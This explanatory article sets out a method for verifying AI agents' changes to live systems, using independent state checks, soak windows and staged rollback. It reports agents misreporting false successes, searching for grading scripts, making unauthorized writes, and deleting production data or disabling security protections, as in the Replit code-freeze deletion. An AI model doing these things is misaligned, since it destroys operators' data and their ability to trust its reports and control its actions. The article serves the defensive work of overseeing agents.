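# Independent verification of AI agents' changes to live systems, with soak windows and staged rollback

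## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Independent verification with soak windows and staged rollback is a method for accepting changes that AI agents make to computer systems already in use. An agent is an AI model that acts on a system through tools such as commands and programming interfaces. Most of its changes are routine, such as editing a setting, restarting a service, writing to a database or deploying new code. A separate verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, checks the system directly, so the agent's own report does not decide whether a change stands. The change stays provisional for a set period, called the soak window. A failed check triggers a staged rollback, which returns the system in steps to its recorded earlier state.

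In order, the sequence is:

1. Record the state. Before the agent acts, a tool outside the agent's control saves the settings, software versions and data that the change could touch, together with normal measurements such as the share of requests that fail.
2. Let the agent act, usually on a small part of the system. In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part first and widen it after each successful check.
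3. Check the observed state, meaning what the system itself shows when the verifier reads it directly: settings, records, running processes, measured traffic. A state check is a test that is true or false of that state, whatever the agent says it did.
4. Wait through the soak window, a set period in which the verifier goes on watching and nobody yet treats the change as accepted.
5. Accept the change or roll it back. Acceptance ends the provisional period and makes the change the new normal state. Rollback returns the system to the recorded earlier state, and a staged rollback does so in ordered steps with a state check after each.

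A staged rollout repeats the checking and waiting at every stage. "Independent" here means that the verifier's evidence, permissions and errors do not come from the agent it judges. This guards against false success, where an agent claims a task is done but the observed state shows it is not. Rollback cannot erase some effects, such as a charge to a customer's card. The remedy for these is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund.

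### A running example

Suppose a shop's order service runs on 200 servers. Together they handle 1,000 requests a second, and 0.1% of those normally fail, about one a second. Each server may hold up to 50 connections to a shared database, which accepts 12,000 connections in total. A request that needs the database borrows a connection. If all 50 are busy, the request waits, and if it waits too long, it times out. Customers have begun to see timeouts, so the operators ask an agent to fix them. The agent decides to raise the limit from 50 to 80 connections per server.

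The agent applies the new setting to 2 servers, then 20, then 100, then all 200. If traffic spreads evenly, each server takes 5 requests a second, so these stages put 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of requests on the new setting. The recorded state holds the old limit of 50 for every server, the normal failure rate and the current number of timeouts.

After each stage, the verifier checks separately whether every server in the stage is running with a limit of 80, whether the failure rate is still near 0.1%, and whether timeouts have become rarer. One of these can be true without the others. On many systems, a server can have the new limit in its configuration file but keep running with the old one until somebody restarts it, so checking the file is not enough to confirm the limit in use.

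### Desired state and observed state

How directly an agent's command produces its effect depends partly on the tool. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes four ways an agent can manage rented machines: typing commands in a shell, calling the provider's programming library, clicking through the provider's web console, or editing "infrastructure as code", files that declare which machines and settings should exist. The console shows the current configuration, and infrastructure-as-code tools keep a copy of the previous state. A shell script does neither unless its author programs it to.

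Operators of large systems now normally declare the state they want, which is called the desired state to distinguish it from the current state. Kubernetes, a platform that runs programs across many machines, is the usual example. An operator declares a desired state, such as three copies of a program, and small programs named controllers repeatedly compare it with the current state and act to close the difference. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, uses the example of a thermostat. The number on the dial is the desired state, the temperature of the room is the current state, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the two together.

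This matters when checking an agent's work, because a successful command may have changed only the desired state. For example, the controller for jobs (tasks that run once and stop) doesn't run them itself. It sends a request to a central server to create the units that will do the work, and other components act on that request until the work is eventually done. Any of these steps can stall. An agent that reports success after receiving the reply "configured" has confirmed only the desired state, and the observed state may match it in two seconds, in ten minutes or never.

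According to the same documentation, a cluster (a set of machines under one Kubernetes installation) may never reach a stable state, because work keeps arriving and controllers keep repairing things. The documentation describes this as harmless as long as the controllers can still make useful changes. But it can mislead a verifier, since a single check can fail during a normal adjustment or pass a minute before the trouble starts, which is a reason to keep checking for a while. Self-adjustment also makes some rollbacks much easier, because an operator can declare the earlier state again and let the controllers work back toward it. This doesn't reverse changes outside the declaration, such as rows that a program wrote to a database in the meantime.

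### Where the parts come from

The choice between accepting a change and undoing it comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a transformation of state with three properties: atomicity (all of it happens or none does), durability (its effects survive failures) and consistency (the transformation is correct). For example, a bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and the database either commits both steps or undoes both.

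Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, carried this idea over to agents, and their system is the closest published relative of the whole sequence. STRATUS is a group of AI agents that repair failures in cloud services. The agents that detect and diagnose a failure can only read. A mitigation agent may write, one plan at a time and at most 20 commands to a plan, and a fourth agent does the undoing. Before the first command, the mitigation agent records the state. After the last, it compares the severity of the system's condition with what it was before, where severity is a weighted count:

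μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of service agreement violations, and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total outage makes μ infinite. If μ is no higher after the plan than before it, the change commits. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples of how severity changes during a plan. When an agent drains work off one machine and rebalances it, severity rises from 12 to 18, then falls to 9, and the plan commits. When an agent installs a faulty software image, severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15. A check halfway through would have rejected the good repair as well as the bad one, so the rule compares severity only at the end of the plan. Because no completed plan leaves the system worse than it was at the start, no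 sequence of completed plans can either.

That guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that only one agent writes at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To help meet the second, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving something to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is not yet possible for every change in a cloud system.

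Their rule also falls short of the full method. It compares severity only once, after the last command, with no soak window, so it would miss a fault that takes an hour to appear. The same agent makes the change and applies the rule. Because the rule requires only that severity end no higher than it started, it would commit a repair that did nothing. Unlike in a database, the path through 24 and 30, which Chen and colleagues describe as hidden, was hidden only from the other agents. Customers using the service at that moment would have encountered it.

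*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a database transaction also has the advantage of writing to a single storage engine that can undo its changes. A single agent task, by contrast, may edit files, insert rows in a database, update a configuration and call a web service, each of which tracks versions in its own way or not at all. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a tool for saving and restoring agents' environments, gives the example of a data-cleaning agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. It can also confuse the agent, because its command history now describes effects that no longer exist.

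Independent verification predates AI agents and comes from fields where software errors can kill people or destroy spacecraft. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers are building the product right, from validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. It uses the definition of "independent" from the IEEE, an engineering professional body, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle flight software called independence the most misunderstood feature of such work and described it as a team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. The report also noted that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification when they should extend it.

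The comparison with human employees is loose, since an AI agent has no salary or line manager, but the separation between producing a result and accepting it still applies. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes this separation using a work queue, where an agent's "done" can make the outcome of an attempt ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence should complete the work.

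Soak windows and staged rollouts come from the way large internet companies release software. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. If a release that breaks 20% of requests receives only 5% of the traffic, it breaks 1% of requests overall, so operators learn of the defect with a twentieth of the failures a full release would cause.

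AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud division, gave NIST, the US standards agency, a detailed account of its own practice that the engineer Clare Liguori had written the year before. Amazon's pipelines release a change to a single machine or container, then to groups of data centers in "waves" of increasing size. After each step, the pipeline waits for a "bake time", Amazon's term for a soak window, to catch what Liguori calls slow-burning problems, which do not appear during the deployment itself. These waits are a large part of why a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Amazon sends configuration changes, the kind of change in the running example, through the same kind of pipeline as code, reasoning that a bad setting can do the same damage.

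None of the parts is new, and work on agents has begun to adopt them, though unevenly. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, lists checking agents' actions against the live system and enforcing rules that allow rollback as two practices, each from a different project. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works on agents that keep state over long periods, found far more attention to storing and retrieving state than to recovering it, and called rollback the rarest capability.

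### Why checks before the action are not enough

Most organizations that let agents work on live systems start with controls that apply before a change is made. Permissions limit which commands an agent can run, a dry run simulates a command without carrying it out, and a person reads and approves the plan. These controls stop many bad changes, and the method described here does not replace them. Amazon requires a colleague to review every change before release, and its suggested checklist includes whether the change can be rolled back without trouble. After that review, the release goes ahead, usually with nobody watching, and stops if alarms on the service's measured behavior go off.

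Approval and permission checks cannot replace the alarms because both happen before the change. An approver can judge whether 80 is a sensible connection limit, and a permission system can confirm that the agent may edit that setting. But no one can know whether the servers will pick up the new limit, or how the database will then behave, until the change is made.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that tests before deployment can predict only so much, and that better tests cannot remove this limit. Any check before deployment compares a change with stated requirements under some model of the environment. The requirements may leave out something people want, and the model may leave out something the real system does. Even a formal proof shows only that the change meets the stated requirements in the modeled environment. Nothing inside the model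 can reveal what it omits, and adding detail cannot establish that it now includes everything important. Extra reviewers who work from the same documents inherit the same omissions.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions, such as an 8-bit adder, a circuit that only adds two small numbers. Its requirement and possible inputs can be stated completely, so a proof in advance can settle whether it has that one property. The same can't be done for a service with live customers, other teams' software and a database that changes daily. Such a service can also start failing after it has been correctly judged to work. Their example is a program for graphics chips that passes its tests and runs well until a driver update leaves it short of memory.

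A control set up in advance may not work as described, so it also needs to be verified. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, its Claude models reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organizations. The models' instructions incorrectly stated that they had no internet access, so finding the error required testing the network itself rather than reading the instructions.

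Still, the later steps depend on the earlier controls to protect the material needed for recovery. Jarmak relates a practitioner's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials gave access to both. The account is self-reported, but the flaw is easy to reproduce. No soak window would have helped, because the recorded state needed for a rollback was lost with the data. Jarmak's remedy is that no credential within the agent's reach should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace the recovery material.

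## Checking a change against the observed state

In a state check, the verifier takes a fresh reading after the agent's change and compares it with the intended result and with the snapshot (the state recorded before the agent acted).

The snapshot is needed because the second reading can't show whether the agent made the change. All 20 servers in the second stage of the rollout may have a limit of 80 because a colleague raised it an hour earlier. In that case the agent did nothing, and its report is false even though the state is right. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the no-op loophole. During a rollback, an operator without the snapshot would reset the limit to 50 and undo the colleague's work.

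A snapshot also shows what should have stayed the same. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, a system for supervising agents that operate applications through the screen. For each task the user specifies a desired state and a set of facts to preserve. To postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the agent must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. TaskVM accepts the result under one rule, in which ⊨ means "satisfies":

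Valid ⇔ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

An agent fails if it moves both the briefing and the flight. If a colleague edits the calendar in the meantime, TaskVM leaves the edit in place and flags the conflict for the user to resolve.

### Four kinds of check

TaskVM's rule covers reaching the target and leaving everything else alone. A system that keeps running after the agent has finished needs two more checks, because a change can disappear at the next restart, and an agent can leave behind things that somebody else must clear up. For the stage with 20 servers, the four kinds of check look like this:

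1. The target was reached. The verifier asks each of the 20 running processes which limit it is using and expects 80 every time. It also counts timeouts on those servers, since the operators wanted fewer timeouts and the higher limit was only a means to that.
2. Nothing else changed. The other 180 servers still run with 50, and every other line of the configuration files matches the snapshot. The failure rate is still near 0.1%, and the database has connections to spare.
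3. The result survives a restart. The verifier takes one of the 20 servers out of service, restarts it and reads the limit again. If the agent changed only the running process, the server comes back with 50.
4. Nothing was left behind. The verifier looks for stray copies of the configuration file, test scripts, temporary logins and alarms that the agent muted while it worked.

The restart check disrupts the system, so it uses only one of the 20 servers. Reading the configuration file is less disruptive but also less reliable, because another tool may rewrite the file when the server starts.

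Checking that nothing else changed takes the most thought. In the third stage, 100 servers have a connection limit of 80 and another 100 still have a limit of 50, so together they may open 13,000 connections to a database that accepts 12,000. Servers open only the connections they need, so a check on connections in use will pass while traffic is light. A check that adds up the limits would fail immediately, but someone has to think of writing it.

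*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents pass these kinds of checks. It tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a command-line tool, on 12 tasks with three attempts per task. The tasks included recovering a hung database node, repairing a degraded storage array and correcting drifted settings in a connection pool. The agents had administrator rights and usually 30 minutes.

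| Category of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: the repair works and data are consistent | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: no residue, stale settings or open incident remains | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

Gao and colleagues sorted the checks into categories by their descriptions, and each category draws on a different mix of tasks. The drop from 91.5% for repairs to lower rates in the other categories therefore doesn't show repairs failing at successive stages. All 486 cleanup checks come from just two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing center, where a rebuilt server's new identity no longer matched a central registry. Only 1 of its 54 cleanup checks passed, because almost every agent left the incident marked as open. The other task involved drifted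 settings in a job scheduler, and 188 of its 432 cleanup checks passed.

So the 38.9% figure is weak evidence of how often agents clean up in general. The study better supports a narrower finding, that every configuration left something unfinished in at least one attempt. Even the best one, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, averaged 89.2% but completed only 28 of 36 attempts perfectly.

In the university task, some agents stopped when the registry listed the server as "approved" and never compared the underlying keys. Others corrected the keys but made a neighboring server unreachable. Strong attempts passed all 15 checks except the one for the incident marker. In another task, agents repaired a network connection without saving the new settings, so the repair could disappear at the next restart.

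### Exact comparison and chosen properties

For an exact comparison, someone prepares a reference copy of how the data should look after the change, and any difference counts as a failure. The alternative is to check only a list of properties that must be true.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business cases, such as returning an order or amending an insurance policy. The main check is a program that compares the final database with a reference, field by field, and requires an exact match. The agent may take its steps in any order. The comparison also catches duplicate tickets and edits to unrelated records, even if nobody anticipated those errors. Separate checks cover requirements that can't be verified from the database.

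Exact comparison can reject a good change when more than one result is acceptable. Suppose the agent found that a slow query was holding connections open and fixed the query. The timeouts would stop, but the change would fail against a reference in which every limit is 80. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining success as reaching any of a set of acceptable states while preserving relevant existing data, though somebody still has to describe the acceptable states correctly.

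Hand-written checks can be too narrow in the same way. OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses scripts to judge the final state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of its own verifier, VAGEN, with those of the scripts and of human evaluators. The scripts accepted 79.2% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that VAGEN accepted, and the humans accepted 94.0%. Much of VAGEN's apparent error therefore came from the scripts rejecting valid work.

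Checks on chosen properties have the opposite weakness. They wrongly accept a change when their author has left out something important, such as the sum of the connection limits. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a compromise that lets a task's author leave some details of the wanted change open while forbidding all other changes. A program compares the snapshots from before and after the change and lists every record that was added, deleted or updated. The author specifies the type of change, the table, the required contents of certain fields and the number of records to expect. Any other difference fails the task, which the paper calls a closed-world rule.

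The closed-world rule works in Agent-Diff because each task runs in an isolated copy of the system where nobody else is writing. In the order service, customers place orders all the time, so two snapshots taken a second apart will differ whatever the agent does. A verifier on a live system can apply the rule only to data that nobody else should be changing, such as the server configuration. For the rest, it needs to check chosen properties or use a log that shows who made each change.

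The checking program can also be faulty, and its faults are more serious on a live system. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a checker that reset the database, replayed the correct solution to obtain a reference, and did not restore the agent's version. When the agent's database was wrong, the first check failed but a second passed, because the database then contained the correct solution the checker had replayed. Running the check twice and comparing the verdicts would reveal such a fault, as would confirming after each check that the system is still as the agent left it.

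Even opening a file can change it. One InfraBench task asks agents to recover a database from its write-ahead log, which holds recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database can trigger the merge and destroy the pages needed for recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 configurations made this kind of mistake while diagnosing a problem. A verifier could make it just as easily, so it should work on a copy or use only commands known not to change the data.

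### Old readings and changes by others

A reading can be accurate but out of date. Large databases keep several copies of their data, and a write usually reaches the main copy before the others, called replicas. A verifier that reads a replica too soon may find a limit of 50 when the main copy already has 80, and reject a good change. The agent can also misjudge whether a write succeeded. If the write succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may repeat the action and charge a customer twice.

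Measurements can be out of date too, because monitoring tools often report averages over time. Suppose the failure rate on the changed servers jumps from 0.1% to 1%, and the verifier reads a five-minute average one minute after the change. Four-fifths of that average comes from before the change, so the reading is only 0.28%. The verifier should read from the main copy where it can, and wait until a measurement covers only the period after the change.

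A harder problem arises when somebody changes the system after the agent reads it but before the agent writes to it. The agent may spend seconds or minutes planning in between, and a change during that time may make its plan unsafe. One defense is a commit guard, a condition that the database checks at the moment of the write. If the condition fails, the database rejects the write.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. In one operation, an agent wants to make a new copy of a dataset the official one. It reads a record, at version 17, showing that the copy has passed validation. Before the agent writes, someone else may mark the validation as failed, which makes the action unsafe and moves the record to version 18. They may instead update an audit counter in the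 same record, which also moves it to version 18 but is harmless. Or they may write a monitoring note elsewhere, which leaves the record at version 17.

The strictest guard checks a global counter and blocks the write after any of these changes. A version guard blocks it whenever the record's version has changed, including after the harmless audit update. A predicate guard checks the facts that make the action safe: the copy has passed validation, nobody has yet made it official, policy allows the action, and the data are intact. Of these changes, only the failed validation causes it to block the write.

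Zheng and colleagues ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database while a second program made a competing change between the read and the write.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

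Five of the 11 scripted conditions were dangerous by design, so the 45.5% means that every dangerous case got through. It does not estimate the risk in real use. Rechecking the state just before writing did no better on its own in this test, because the competing change always came after the check. When competing changes came at random times, the same check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the gap between check and write was so short. For a slow-thinking agent, most of the benefit may therefore come from rechecking right before the write, with a guard covering the last few milliseconds.

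The safety of a version guard also depends on whether the model or the software around it supplies the version number. In a test with requests written by three small models, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions when the guard used the number in the model's request, and in none when the software recorded the number at the time of reading. Phi-4-mini gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. The other two models copied the number much more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on that when the software can record it.

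The predicate guard looks best in the table, but it covers only the conditions its author wrote down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, and it missed all five in every trial. One was adding workers to a job after the pool's quota had run out. The connection limit could fail in the same way if another service took the database's spare connections while the agent was planning. The other two guards also missed the quota hazard, because the quota was in a separate table that neither monitored.

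An extra condition is not enough to cover a second table. Zheng and colleagues tested deleting a file that another record had just begun to use, with an added check for such references. The check worked when the reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where the other write was still in progress. Unsafe deletions fell to zero only when both writers had to acquire the same lock before checking the data.

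The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries. In cases where any retry would have been unsafe, agents retried after 48.2% of refusals when they learned only that the version had changed and received a reading from a replica. They retried after 1.6% of refusals when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.

### Looking behind the screen

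For agents that work by clicking and typing, the screen does not reliably show the observed state. Text appears in an editor before anyone saves it, and a settings page may show a choice that the application never stored. TaskVM's verifier checks only fresh screenshots, so it can confirm only what an application displays.

VAGEN first examines the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then earlier screenshots. If these are not enough to reach a verdict, it runs commands to inspect files, settings and processes, or operates the application itself. On the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs, its verdicts matched the human evaluators' 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best method that only reviewed the recorded screenshots and actions.

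Access to stored data explains only part of that advantage. VAGEN also often found the missing evidence by opening the right window. Its accuracy, measured against the benchmark's scripts, was 83.1%. That fell to 82.0% when Cui and colleagues removed the tools for running commands and code, and to 79.4% when they removed the ability to operate applications.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for what counts as evidence. Its verifier first explores the device or computer to learn where applications keep their data, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. It treats the agent's completion message as a claim, which it can use to decide where to look but not to confirm a requirement. To confirm one, it must read something that lasts, such as a file or database record, and it can use the current screen only as supporting evidence. To reject a requirement,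 it needs two separate checks that agree. If it can neither confirm nor reject a requirement, it gives no verdict.

VeriCUA wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs on Android tasks, 13.9% on desktop tasks and 5.4% on tasks in scientific software. A model that judged the supplied observations in a single pass wrongly accepted 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of false completion reports. The tradeoff was that it gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs. On a live system, a change without a verdict should stay provisional until a person or a further check can settle it.

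Sun and colleagues restrict the verifier to a fixed list of read-only commands to keep it from altering what it inspects. They also compare digital fingerprints of the stored data taken before and after each set of checks.

Agents can use some of the same techniques on their own work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by a team at Huawei, describes an agent that receives a new picture of the window after each action and can read saved files back from disk. It scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, while Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model, Claude Opus 5. It is unclear how much the checking contributed. Removing the checks after each action lowered the score by 2 points out of 49, and the team could not trace either lost point to a missing check. The agent could still read saved files during that test, so the test did not measure how much reading them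 helped.

### Correct results by forbidden routes

The main objection to judging a change by its end state is that acceptable and unacceptable actions can produce the same state. To apply the new limit, an agent might restart 20 servers one by one, or restart them all at once and drop every request they were handling, and ten minutes later the servers would look the same. It might also switch off an alarm while it works and switch it on again afterward.

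*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers and the final database largely determines the score. In 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent broke a rule, gave the customer false information or failed to serve the customer properly. The paper calls these runs corrupt successes. Four of its checks compare the agent's actions with the rules, the agent's statements about the rules with the actual rules, the data it reported with the data it had read, and the actions it claimed with the actions it took.

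These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as a violation. Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent left a customer's question unanswered, and GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a successor to τ-bench, where 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores contained a violation. But in most of the violations recorded across all the Claude runs, the agent sent the customer text and issued a command in the same message, which a rule forbade but which often makes no difference to the result.

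*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts something narrower and more relevant to live systems: changes that the user did not authorize. It covers 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. For each task, its authors specify the set A of permitted writes, including minor bookkeeping. A program extracts the set W of successful writes from the action log, and anything in W but not in A is a violation:

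violations = W \ A

Across 11 models, 15.2% of the 2,211 runs contained at least one violation, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained a violation, which is probably the better figure for an agent with clear instructions. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, which completed slightly more tasks than Gemini.

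The objection is therefore right about verifiers that check only the end state, so verifiers should also check the action log. For the connection limit, the permitted actions would be changing one setting on 20 named servers and restarting each server, no more than two at a time. The log would show a mass restart or a muted alarm even if the final state did not. Somebody still has to decide what to permit, but comparing the log with the list of permitted actions needs no judgment from a model.

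A verifier can also make such a comparison before the change takes effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a system that holds an agent's lasting changes inside a controlled boundary and compares them with what the application approved. It commits the changes and lets later steps continue only if the two match. For example, it would block an approved database update that also creates an unapproved notification. In tests on 206 business tasks, the system let every clean run through and blocked every incorrect commit. It can hold back only effects that occur inside its boundary.

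When nobody has written a list of permitted actions, a model can review the log for dangerous ones. Gao and colleagues did this for InfraBench, and 27 of 16,511 commands remained flagged. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the grading scripts or a published solution. The other five included deleting live database copies to force a recovery and switching off a security protection across seven machines because one program was in the way. The review may have missed other dangerous commands, because it was incomplete and logs were missing for many attempts, including 35 of 36 for one configuration. Such a check is reliable only if the agent's tools write the log, since an agent that misreports its results could also omit commands from a log it wrote itself.

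## Why the verifier must be independent of the agent

The easiest way to find out whether a change worked is to ask the agent that made it, since the agent usually writes a summary anyway. A separate verifier takes more work, and it is only worth having if agents wrongly report success often enough to matter and the verifier doesn't make the same mistakes.

### How often agents wrongly report success

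*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds phone company customers to the airline and shop customers. The benchmark scores runs by their final state, so it identifies failed runs without relying on what the agent wrote. A program then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A message such as "Your refund has been processed" counted as a false success, and an admission of failure or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Human labels matched the program's 91.5% of the time in a sample of 200.

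| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

An operator deciding whether to believe a particular report needs a slightly different number, the share of success claims that are false. That share was 11% to 12% for the airline and the shop, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

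False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before answering, but in these runs it mostly used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, and false successes almost disappeared. The second observer may explain this, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain with a second observer, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differed from the others in other respects too.

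The same study reports a much higher figure for AppWorld, a benchmark of email, shopping and payment tasks, where agents claimed success at the end of 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. Those agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, models from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

Newer agents can be much better at judging their own work. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. A hidden verifier checked the physical result, and the agents never saw its verdict. GPT-6 Astra reported success 57 times and was right 54 times. Claude Opus 5 reported success 49 times and was right 36 times. Moving blocks in a simulator is very different from changing servers, and the counts are small. Still, if Astra's rate held for an operator accepting 200 reported successes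 a month, about ten of them would be failures.

Reports on real software work contain more errors, partly because they contain more claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents. Each report was compared with the record of commands and results before it, and 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. A wrong count of files was enough for a report to be included in that figure, so not all of them falsely claimed success. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

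In one of those withdrawn claims, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for the previous version, which was still running. The new build had not started. A verifier that checked the service's health without checking its version would have accepted the change too.

Agents often do not check the results of their edits at all. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analyzed 45 working sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, and for 186 of them (57.8%) there was no test or other proof between the edit and the mark. Much of that work may have been fine, but in these cases the mark showed only that the agent had finished editing.

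### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case of a wrong report about a live system, the agent was too pessimistic. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

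The agent admitted the deletion, then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Many of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

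If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data that still existed. So an operator needs to check the recovery copies, as well as the live system, independently of the agent. The freeze also failed because the agent was told not to write to the database but could still do so. Masad announced remedies that included automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most here because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

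### AI judges that read the transcript

A common alternative to checking the system is to give the transcript of the agent's run to a second AI model and ask whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges of the τ²-bench runs, with five different prompts. Each judge scored every run for how likely it was to be a false success. Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

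The judges' best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same model reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen. Confident language was part of the problem. Three of the judges rated runs with confident endings as substantially more complete than runs with admissions of failure, whatever the actual outcome. But even with all of the agent's own text removed, the best judge reached only 0.605.

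A simple program that counted words and phrases did better. If people could review only 10% of runs, those selected by the program would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for those selected by the best judge. But about half of the program's alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help people decide which runs to review first, but it is too unreliable to decide whether a change should stand.

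The five models in these results date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't set a general limit on AI judges. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the newer GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a coding agent's report against the session's record. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When asked only in general terms to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So both a better model and a more exact procedure are likely to help.

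Even a perfect reader of transcripts can find only what the transcript contains. If the agent in the running example never queries the servers for the limit they are using, the transcript won't show which limit is in effect.

AI judges remain useful for questions that are hard to turn into an exact test. Spotify uses one to decide whether an agent did more than the user asked. Its blog post *Background Coding Agents* reports that the judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions. In about half of those cases, the agent then corrects its work. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so it is unclear how many of those vetoes were right or how many bad changes it let through.

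### What the verifier should not share with the agent

An independent verifier needs its own data source, credentials and context, and it should fail for different reasons than the agent does. A verifier can still depend on the agent even if it runs as a separate program or comes from a different company.

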